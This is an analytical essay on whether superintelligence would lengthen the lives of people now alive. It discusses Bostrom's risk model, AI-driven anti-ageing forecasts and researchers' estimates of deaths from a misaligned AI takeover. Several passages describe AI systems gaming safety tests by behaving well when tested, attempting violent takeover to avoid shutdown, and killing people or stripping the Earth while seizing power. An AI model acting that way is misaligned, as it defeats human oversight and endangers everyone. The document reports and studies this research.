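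Several commenters also pointed out that Bostrom's model leaves out outcomes worse than death. A misaligned AI, or an aligned one serving a small group of powerful people, might keep others alive in such conditions. Bostrom's formulas give life after a successful launch a positive value and assume no further life after a failed one, so the lowest value they can produce is zero.

Misalignment could also undermine the safety tests that Bostrom adds to a later version of the model. In that version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and the risk could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Developers can launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which improves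 the expected result.

In the model, these tests provide only weak evidence, but the system does not game them. A dangerous system that recognised tests and behaved well during them could pass every time. In his criticism of Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment this way, and says there is growing evidence that present systems are beginning to have the awareness needed to do so. If a system did this, repeated passes could lead developers to launch it sooner when they should wait.

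### Objections and replies

One commenter used footnote 21 to argue against the whole approach. If P(doom) can mean the share of people who die, then a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrible. The commenter thought anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble even worse, because the 3% who survive in the second option could have descendants.

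Bostrom, who does not claim to support any particular policy, replied that the 97% limit shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, and not what risk is acceptable, because the simple model ignores risk aversion and how the benefits are distributed. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed, and that some people object to unequal results even when everyone had the same chance.

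The commenter answered that the same problem applies to the later models, with smaller numbers. For example, at a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, launching on the best date still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing also helps a government that declines to stop a launch more than it helps the company that carries it out.

Another commenter calculated the effect of people giving up a modest 10% of their expected years for the sake of future generations. In the case with a 50% risk and 10% progress, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch by about two-thirds, from 18.6% to about 6%. The exact date that is best for the living matters much less than it seems, because expected years fall slowly on either side of it.

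A third objection concerned the person-affecting view itself. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had applied it, they would have risked everything on very slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. The simple model does not quite imply this, since gaining 1,400 years of life is worth the risk only if the chance of success is above about 3%. But a larger gain would justify a slimmer chance, so the objection has force against anyone who treats the view as a complete moral theory. Bostrom replied that he regards it only as one possible part of a more plausible view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies.

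The model does not postpone the launch forever, as was feared, because the risk falls during the delay. The worry was that the people alive a year from now would again have 40 years left on average, so if the best delay today is three years, the best delay then might again be three years, and so on without end. But in the case with a 50% starting risk, the risk is 45% after one year and the best remaining delay is 8.4 years instead of 9.4, so the launch date stays the same.

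People might still delay advanced AI for other reasons. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates each time at the edge of the cold water. He adds that the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, and so have a personal reason to wait. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries more about it if a single developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion.

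Häggström objects more to how Bostrom presents the mathematics than to the mathematics itself. He calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom tell critics that he had only calculated what one moral view implies. He thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the interests of future generations for later work that may never appear. Some commenters also feared that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration and forget its assumptions. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible.

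Häggström also says the model misrepresents what people now alive want. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks building superintelligence should require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

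In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom said that a patient may want an analysis of the risks before deciding about surgery, and that such an analysis can be useful whoever makes the decision. He does not expect the decision about superintelligence to be made in the most legitimate way, and he thinks the practical question is how people with different interests might try to influence it.

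## Whether an aligned superintelligence would deliver long lives

In Bostrom's formulas, everyone who survives a launch gets the new medicine, but an aligned AI could fail to provide it. Ageing might be impossible to stop, or the treatments might come too late for people now alive. They might reach only some of those people, either because delivery is hard or because whoever directs the AI doesn't want everyone to have them.

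### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known case that AI could treat ageing soon enough is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes what AI might bring if everything goes right. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

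Amodei argues from how biology has advanced so far. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. Many of these discoveries could have come much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few researchers also tend to make several such discoveries. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery, and that AI could raise it at least tenfold.

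He does not expect a hundredfold increase, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since AI could pursue many projects at once, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

Alignment also slows life-extension research. Amodei notes that many things can't be done without breaking laws or harming people, and that an aligned AI would not want to do them. An AI indifferent to human welfare could try a dangerous drug on thousands of people at once, while an aligned one would have to wait for volunteers and watch for side effects.

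Amodei expects medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease, cut cancer deaths by perhaps 95% and double the human lifespan to about 150 by the end of the compressed century. After that, people might reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds years of life at least as fast as people live them, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows this. He also warns that existing Alzheimer's damage may be very difficult to reverse. A healthy 40-year-old might therefore gain much more than an 85-year-old with dementia, who has a more urgent reason to want faster AI.

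Amodei calls a doubled lifespan "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the 20th century. But, as he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, so it shows little about whether anyone can slow ageing. His animal evidence is more relevant, since some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles live for 200 years. At Davos in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that if doubling the lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, and AI can do a century's work in five to ten years, then AI might double it in five to ten years. Nobody knows whether human scientists could double it in 100 years.

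### Slow feedback from human bodies

*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this timetable on the grounds that AI companies built language and image models from billions of examples on the internet, and no comparable collection exists for the chemistry of human bodies. The author guesses that scientists have only 0.01% of the data they would need to cure ageing, and says that gathering the rest would require the consent of millions of people. Feedback is also slow, because it may take decades to learn whether a drug has slowed ageing without doing harm, whereas a user can see at once whether an AI has drawn a good picture.

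Amodei expects AI to run experiments and invent instruments, which would produce the missing data, so the shortage of data is a weaker objection to him than it seems. Slow feedback from experiments is harder to overcome. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, explains that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. One laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling its results. McCarty thinks researchers can remove many such delays, for example by replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one that divides every 9.4 minutes. But a treatment for ageing must eventually work in people, who would still age at the same rate however fast the bacteria divide.

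A commenter on the forum post suggested ways round this. A superintelligence could test drugs on trillions of tiny tissue samples, on worms that live only a few weeks, or on bodies donated to science. It might also simulate the human body from the atoms up. The author replied that biology has no basic laws from which anyone could simulate a whole body, and that microscopic repair machines would kill thousands of patients in unexpected ways before they worked. Tests on worms and mice can also be misleading. *F Cancer*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, cites an analysis in which 92% of drugs that worked in animals had toxicity problems in humans. The commenter agreed that a superintelligence would probably not cure death "quickly and easily", but still thought that an aligned one could plausibly develop a cure for ageing quickly.

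The same dispute arose in the discussion of *The costs of caution*. One commenter noted that scientists designed the COVID vaccine very quickly, and that trials, manufacture and distribution took most of the time. Another replied that AI could speed up those steps too. It might find ways to verify drugs so reliably that regulators would stop requiring human trials, or that patients would buy the drugs in countries where they were legal. The equivalent of 100 million highly competent remote workers could plan how to use every factory and lorry, train new staff and guide them in real time. Even if trials and manufacture took years, a cure for cancer that would otherwise have come in 2200 might still arrive in 2040.

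Amodei adds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He expects testing a very effective drug to take about a year. Even a trial of an ageing treatment could be that quick if it began with old people. Suppose 5% of 80-year-olds normally die within a year, and a treatment halves their risk. If 1,000 of them received the treatment and 1,000 a placebo, about 25 people in the first group and 50 in the second would die in the first year, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The trial could not show whether the treatment would keep someone healthy for centuries, but patients would not need to know that before taking it.

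Few younger people die in any given year, so researchers studying them would need a biomarker, a measurement that shows early whether someone is ageing more slowly. Amodei thinks this may be the most important missing tool. It would have to be hard for a drug to improve the measurement without improving health.

### What ageing researchers have found so far

Researchers have started to test such measurements. International Business Times' *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* (2026) describes a trial of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a deadly lung disease. Insilico analysed blood from 42 of the 71 patients using six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from chemical patterns. All six showed lower biological ages in patients who took the drug and little change in those on a placebo. OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences have also used AI to redesign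 proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, though only in the laboratory. No treatment has yet lengthened healthy human life in a trial.

Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, calls the analysis exploratory in his newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي قد يضاعف عمر الإنسان* ("AI may double the human lifespan", 2026) and says the result does not mean that patients became years younger. He thinks AI may eventually double average lifespans, but describes this as an ambition that nobody can prove today. Insilico needed only 18 months to find a candidate molecule for its drug, but testing it has taken longer. The drug has since gone through laboratory studies and two stages of human trials, and has now entered a third.

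Zhavoronkov's drug business gives him a commercial reason for optimism, yet his timetable is slower than Amodei's. At a Bank of America event in February 2025, he hoped people would be able to control ageing within 20 to 30 years. Marcus calls Amodei's prediction "deluded". The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects escape velocity by 2032, which Zerkalo.az's *Прогноз* (2026) describes as his personal forecast and not a scientific consensus. Gizmodo reported in January 2025 that S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing at the University of Illinois at Chicago, wished people would stop promising lives of 100, 120 or 150 years.

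Olshansky was talking about treatments now in development, and Marcus about the next decade, so neither shows that a superintelligence would fail to deliver long lives. But their doubts are a good reason not to treat the 1,400-year figure as the expected result of alignment, since that figure requires medicine to keep people's risk of death at a young adult's level permanently.

Delay would reduce average lifespan less than failure would. If treatments arrived ten years after launch, roughly 8% of people now alive would have died, most of them old or already ill. After a 30-year wait, the share would be between a fifth, at today's death rate, and about half, at the rate Bostrom uses. Even then, if the treatments reached all the survivors and kept their risk of death at the young-adult level, everyone alive at launch would live an average of roughly 700 to 1,100 years.

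### Getting treatment to everyone

Amodei is less confident that AI can overcome inequality than that it can invent cures, because poverty and corruption are harder to solve with intelligence alone. Average income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

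His best examples are campaigns against infectious disease, such as the one that eradicated smallpox. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment, and altering mosquitoes could protect people who never see a doctor. Ageing has no similar shortcut, because everyone ages and health workers would have to treat each person individually, perhaps repeatedly.

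A useful drug can also fail to reach patients in rich countries because it is unprofitable to make or too expensive to buy. Marcus quotes the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky, who notes that new antibiotics are unprofitable because doctors must use them sparingly to prevent resistance. A treatment for ageing would have billions of potential customers, but a company could still set a price that most of them could not afford. Amodei expects competition to lower prices and voters in rich countries to demand access. He also expects some people to refuse treatment, and does not think it would be right to force them.

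### Aligned to whom

An aligned AI does what people intend, but this definition doesn't specify which people. Most alignment work today tries to make systems carry out their users' tasks well without causing disasters. A system that achieved this perfectly could design a cure for ageing on request and then help its owner keep the cure from everyone else. It would be aligned with its owner, but the people denied the cure would not live any longer.

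Even a democratic owner might put conditions on treatment. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI and offer its benefits to other countries in exchange for their support. He hopes that rivals would eventually accept the same bargain. If those benefits included medicine, an 80-year-old's access to treatment could depend on whether her government had joined the coalition in time. A dictator with the same lead might reserve treatment for loyal supporters, or withhold it from a rival who might otherwise outlive him.

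Sharing the treatment would probably be cheap, since the AI could do much of the work of making and delivering it. A ruler would therefore need only a little goodwill to treat everyone. But it is hard to say how much goodwill to expect, because there is no historical example of a small group controlling such a valuable treatment without needing other people's labour to produce it.

### How far to cut the average

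Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, which Bostrom puts at 40. Let LA be the average after an aligned superintelligence is launched, including people who never get the medicine. If the medicine gives half of the people alive 1,400 years and the rest still have 40, LA is (1,400 + 40)/2, or 720 years.

The table extends this to other shares. It also includes a smaller gain of 120 more years, roughly what a person of average age would get from a lifespan of 150. The risk limits come from Bostrom's launch-now-or-never model, as does the 97% figure.

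| Share of people treated | LA if treatment gives 1,400 years | Risk limit | LA if treatment gives 120 years | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,400 | 97% | 120 | 67% |
| Half | 720 | 94% | 80 | 50% |
| One in ten | 176 | 77% | 48 | 17% |
| One in a hundred | 54 | 25% | 41 | 2% |

With the 1,400-year prize, the limit barely changes if half of the population gets treatment, but it falls to 77% if only one person in ten does and to 25% if one in a hundred does. With the smaller prize, the limit falls much faster, reaching 17% if one person in ten gets treatment. Discounting also makes the limit fall faster. At Bostrom's 3% discount rate, treating half of the population instead of everyone lowers the limit for the 1,400-year prize from 44% to 28%.

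The averages also don't show who bears the risk. Suppose that a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise leads to treatment for half of people. Those who would get treatment can expect 1,120 years, and the others only 32, eight fewer than if nobody had launched. If nobody knew which half they would be in, they might all accept the gamble for its average of 576 years. But a poor farmer and a rich investor can probably guess which half they would be in, and the farmer could reasonably refuse a gamble that the investor accepts.

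No evidence settles the right value of LA, but a cautious supporter of acceleration might give each of the two prizes in the table a 50% chance, and assume that treatment arrives ten years after launch and reaches half of the people still alive. LA would then be about 370 years, roughly a quarter of Bostrom's figure but more than nine times L0. If AI could do no more than eliminate age-related disease, which Ashwin and colleagues calculate would add 17.4 years, and the treatment reached half of humanity, LA would be about 49 years and the risk limit about 18%.

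Even if launching an aligned AI gives very disappointing results, average remaining life can still exceed 40 years, because people who get no treatment keep the years they already had and any treatment raises the average. This holds only if the people who control the AI leave everyone else no worse off. If they used it to wage war or starve their opponents, the average could fall below 40 years even though the AI had done exactly what they asked.

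## How many people a misaligned takeover would leave alive

People who get no medicine from an aligned AI usually keep the years they already had, but a misaligned AI that takes over could kill them. The share of people it would kill is f. Every published figure for f is someone's judgement, because no such takeover has ever happened.

The value of f is different from the chance of extinction. It is 50% if there is a 50% chance that everyone dies, and also 50% if half of humanity is certain to die.

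### Greenblatt's estimate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed attempt to estimate the death toll in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that a misaligned takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people now alive, and that it would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

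His definition of death is broad. He counts people as dead if they are drastically altered without their consent, for example by an AI that rewires their brains so that they approve of it, even if their bodies are still alive. He also counts people as dead if their brains are scanned and a copy is run on a computer (uploading), unless they agree to it or would accept it on reflection. Anyone who thinks an uploaded copy of them would be somebody else would put f higher than he does, because he counts some uploaded people as survivors.

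Greenblatt does not seem to count people who die of old age under the AI's rule as killed by the takeover. An earlier estimate of his excluded cases where the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan without making them immortal, so the survivors he counts may or may not get new medicine.

He describes three ways a takeover could kill people. The AIs might kill them to win or keep power, the AIs' industry might make the Earth uninhabitable, or the AIs might actively want to kill or alter people.

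### Why it would be cheap to spare people

Greenblatt thinks that AIs with effectively all power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of growth. They would build factories and power plants and use them to build more, and the expansion might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for energy and materials. Whether people survive then depends on how many resources it would take to protect them and how many the AIs would be willing to use.

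For the AIs, the main drawback of keeping people alive is delay. They could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while they moved people in. Greenblatt thinks this would probably slow them down by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

Because the universe is expanding, a delay in setting out would put a few of the most distant galaxies permanently out of the AIs' reach. But the AIs would have billions of years to use the rest, and a month is only about one 120-billionth of ten billion years. Greenblatt estimates that the AIs would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. An AI willing to give up even that much to keep people alive would therefore spare them.

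*Astronomical Waste* argues that people should accept a long delay in colonizing space if it makes success more likely, because the delay would lose only a small fraction of the future's potential value. Similarly, a patient AI could treat people kindly even if this slowed its expansion, because it would lose only a small fraction of the resources it could eventually use.

Leaving the Earth habitable would take more of the AI's resources than putting people in shelters. Greenblatt estimates that it would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one, which he thinks would still use up under a billionth of its total resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI with a very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or keep them only as uploads.

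The AI might spare people because it picked up some concern for them during training. It might also spare them in exchange for something. It could one day meet aliens who value humans and would trade for their survival, or it could engage in acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but who each predict what the other would do in return. For example, an AI might spare humanity because it expects that some distant civilisation rewards AIs that do so. When a commenter asked Greenblatt how much of his optimism came from each source, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from the AI's own concern.

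### When a small motive is not enough

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save most people.

The AIs might be impatient. If an AI cares much more about this year than about the distant future, it could lose more than a millionth of what it values from a month's delay, and a tiny motive to keep humans alive would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since they have less to gain from a long future and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

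Several AIs might also be racing each other. An AI that paused to build shelters could lose a large share of everything to a rival that didn't, unless they all agreed to pause.

Finally, an AI that cares slightly about keeping people alive might never act on it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even those that take few resources. Greenblatt thinks AIs might be better at this, because they would be managing such a large expansion anyway.

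Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt then makes the estimate slightly more optimistic, because the AIs might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

### Killing to win, and killing on purpose

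The cost argument applies to AIs that have already won, so it gives little reason to expect an AI to spare people during the takeover itself. If mass killing made victory much more likely, an AI would need a strong motive to hold back. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people, since it would have more trouble ensuring victory without killing them. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people.

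Greenblatt finds some comfort in human coups, which often kill surprisingly few people. Commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not need one. He answered that an AI that gains power gradually has little reason to kill people early, because that would provoke a stronger response, and that by the end people would hardly be in its way.

Another commenter worried that an AI might start a nuclear war, since machines could survive one better than people. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter accepted that their own, higher estimate was probably out of date.

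The amount of violence may also depend on how much time the AI has. *quick polls on agi doom* (2025), a small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that companies replace their models quickly. A model that expects its developers to shut it down within a year might attempt a violent takeover despite poor odds, while one that had escaped could wait until it no longer needed violence.

Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to kill people as an end in itself. Humans are prominent in training data, so an AI might acquire strange preferences about them, but he thinks it would probably settle on something less specific after reflection. An AI might also kill people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them.

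| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share die, about 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |
| Active wishes to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

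The average shares can't simply be added together, because they count some of the same deaths. Greenblatt starts with the 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people would die on average, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points, for a total of about 50%.

He has changed his estimates several times. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later cut that to about 20%. In the comments on his 2025 notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people from about 25% to 35%. If his other numbers stayed the same, f would rise to a little under 60%.

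### Would a misaligned AI care at all?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would burn the biosphere for energy and surround the sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. He adds that it would have a reason to get rid of humanity, which had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. A commenter replied that the AI could easily prevent people from building a rival, because assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

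Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Soares's post that a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but the chance is more like 50% than 99%. He has separately said that his probability of most people dying is close to the share he expects to die on average, so he would put f at roughly 50% too.

Christiano thinks the AI probably would care a little about human survival. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and notes that people would spend far more on things they care about only slightly, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He considers war between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner would gain the AIs as a group almost nothing, but it could decide which of them wins.

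Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because one AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. He also believes that making an AI care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build improved imitations of humans and discard the real ones. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI's slight concern for humans would protect the people who already exist.

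In his replies, Soares said he was not arguing with high confidence against survival in some small corner of the universe, such as an alien zoo. He and Yudkowsky sound more certain in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though they say the book's title does not express complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

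A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of Greenblatt's notes estimated at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would have any of these motives. The commenter gave about 1% to concern acquired in training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The commenter argued that developers who could make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with 10–15% would raise f to about 90%.

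Training could fail to make an AI obedient and still leave it with some concern for people, though the commenter is right that a takeover would be evidence that alignment had gone badly wrong. Greenblatt thinks AIs could come to respect the wishes of existing people without much deliberate effort, as humans have to some extent. One critic objected that humans are a single example and that minds formed under different conditions will want different things.

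### Peaches, apples and galaxies

Another commenter argued that caring slightly about something does not imply spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of all the galaxies within reach might still be a whole galaxy. An AI might prefer a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, and still prefer one more galaxy to keeping them.

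Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. He said even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought this was a reasonable description of humans but a poor one of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns reward. If the commenter is right, there is little reassurance in the fact that sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, because the AI would weigh their survival against what else it could do with the galaxy.

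An AI might also spare people because they are useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength do not guarantee catastrophe. It considers in turn an AI that humans can credibly punish, one too strong to punish that must compete with rivals for what humans produce, one without rivals, and one with no long-term stake in humanity's future. Soares would expect any protection of this kind to be temporary. He says that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that a capable enough AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner.

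### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin puts f at around 89%. He expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or almost everyone. Including the possibility that no takeover happens, he gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of humanity, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of something in between.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would resist desperately, and they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would need an oddly precise amount of concern for people, enough to take power without killing them but too little to protect them from its factories. Levin also argues that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low during a pandemic, but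 deaths can rise more than tenfold once hospitals are overwhelmed.

He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This supports his view that a middling death toll is unlikely, but it doesn't show which extreme is more likely. Also, people could resist the AI's factories only if they still had some power, but Greenblatt's cost argument is about AIs that have already taken nearly all of it.

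Levin doubts that AIs would be rational, which challenges the cost argument more directly. When current AI systems defy people, he writes, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that extinction needs its own explanation, beyond the reasons to expect a disaster, because people live in many places and conditions and some could adapt even after severe disruption. The paper gives no probability of extinction. Dispersal would help people survive a war or a pandemic, but much less so an AI that kept control for centuries and changed the whole planet's climate.

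### Why the number matters more to the living

Greenblatt writes that moving from 90% expected deaths to 25% probably shouldn't change what people do. Christiano says the exact figure has little effect on how much he cares about AI risk, and Soares cares mostly about the long-term future of the universe. All three expect a takeover to make the long-term future worse even if nobody died, though Christiano thinks that future might not be terrible. This may be why Christiano and Soares both said in 2023 that they had not thought much about how many people would survive.

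A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. On the person-affecting view, the value of f matters a lot. If a launch has a 20% chance of causing a takeover and f is 95%, a person alive at the launch has a 19% chance of dying in the takeover and a 1% chance of surviving it. If f is 50%, both chances are 10%, and the person's expected lifespan depends much more on how the AI treats survivors.

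## Whether the survivors would get medicine

People who survived a misaligned takeover would still grow old. If the AI left them to live much as people do now, their average remaining life (LS) would be about 40 years, the same as if nobody had built superintelligence. If it treated ageing as well as Bostrom hopes an aligned AI would, LS would be about 1,400 years. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of LS. An estimate could start from the AI's reason for sparing people, since it would need to cure them if it wanted them to live, but not if it merely avoided killing them.

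### What people have said about it

Hardly anyone has written directly about medicine after a takeover. The closest discussion is an exchange between Christiano and a commenter on one of Soares's posts. Christiano had argued that an AI might spend a trillionth of its resources on respecting the preferences of weaker beings. The commenter worried that readers would take this to mean a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a long and happy life, perhaps longer than they could have had without AI. A selfish reader might not find that so bad compared with an indefinite pause in which they would probably die of old age.

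The commenter meant this as a warning, but it is also the life-extension case for launching an AI that might be misaligned. Christiano replied that a 50% chance of being killed is practically as alarming as a 95% chance, and that he had also mentioned losing control of the future. He didn't address the point about old age.

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt mentions lifespan only to say that he doesn't count an AI as killing people if it gives them a normal lifespan and "fails to grant immortality". Soares, in a discussion with Christiano, doubted that a misaligned AI would give existing people a "glorious transhumanist future", which would presumably include an end to ageing. Barnett discusses what misaligned AIs might do for people, but considers only AIs that trade with people instead of seizing power.

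Katja Grace has talked about hopes for longer life, though not about life after a takeover. *Alex P's Shortform* paraphrases her as saying that many people may oppose slowing AI down because they see it as a genie that will solve ageing, and they expect to die before anything else solves it. Yudkowsky and Soares have written about how an AI might treat people it cared about slightly, but they mostly discuss whether those people's lives would be good rather than how long they would be.

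### Why an AI might let people live

An AI might come out of training with a rule against killing people and no wish to help them. Letting them die of old age wouldn't break that rule. LS would then be about 40 years, unless people developed better medicine themselves. A commenter on Soares's post expects something similar from AIs trained on human culture, which might learn to respect other beings' boundaries. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they were already there, and would do the same for a species of intelligent octopus. It might also be reluctant to interfere with human medical research. But if the rule also forbade letting people come to harm, the AI would have to treat ageing.

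If the AI instead wants the people now alive to stay alive, it would have a strong reason to cure ageing, which would otherwise kill them, and then to prevent the accidents and suicides that remained. Bostrom's 1,400-year figure assumes a yearly death rate of 0.07%. An AI that halved this rate by keeping everyone indoors and under constant watch would raise the average to about 2,800 years. LS could therefore be higher than LA, the average after aligned success, even if people were effectively in prison. The AI might even freeze people to prevent accidents, but they would gain nothing unless it eventually revived them.

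An AI could want humanity to survive without wanting each person to survive. A critic of *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, which offers AIs reasons to preserve humanity, points out that conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion of them, since a few thousand would be enough. An AI that wanted humans only as an example of their species could likewise keep a small population and let each generation die at 80.

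An AI might also care about what people want. Most people with cancer want a cure, so the AI would offer one and let people refuse it. Christiano thinks this kind of help doesn't require the AI to solve deep philosophical problems. If someone tries to help a group of creatures and they clearly hate the result, the natural response is to try something else. On this view, LS would be close to LA. But an AI that had taken over would presumably care only a little about people's wishes, because most people wouldn't have wanted it to take over.

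Finally, the AI might be indifferent to people and leave them alone because they owned nothing it could use. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses ideas from evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people or purposely avoid them, rather than subjugate or kill them. But its argument is based on cases where both sides are powerful, and people would have almost no power after a takeover. As Soares and Greenblatt argue, an indifferent AI that wanted to expand would probably destroy the conditions people need to live. Indifference could spare people only if the AI had modest ambitions or built elsewhere, and the survivors would then have whatever medicine they could still make.

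### Buying medicine from a misaligned AI

An AI could also provide medicine because somebody paid for it. Barnett imagines misaligned AIs that have legal rights, work for pay and trade with people, and he argues that both sides would gain. A hospital could buy a cancer drug from such an AI even if the AI didn't care about the patients, just as hospitals now buy drugs from companies whose shareholders may care only about profit.

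Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover to exclude cases in which AIs get power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deal. By that definition, an AI that gave every country a cure for ageing in return for control of that country's industry, and kept its promises, would not have taken over.

People would be in a much weaker position if the AI could take what it wanted. One critic of Barnett explains this with a standard idea from negotiation, that nobody accepts a deal worse than what they could get by walking away. If an AI can exterminate humanity, it has no selfish reason to give people more resources than it would use to exterminate them. Extermination takes fewer resources as the AI grows stronger, so an agreement worth keeping for the AI in the first year may not be worth keeping in the tenth. People could try to protect themselves with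 a device that destroys valuable resources if the AI breaks the agreement, but a stronger AI would be better at disabling the device.

Whether survivors kept benefiting would therefore depend heavily on how the treatment worked. If a single injection stopped ageing permanently, patients who had already received it would keep the benefit even if the AI later broke the agreement. If they needed a new dose every month, the AI could stop supplying it. A published recipe would be safer, as long as people still had factories that could make the drug.

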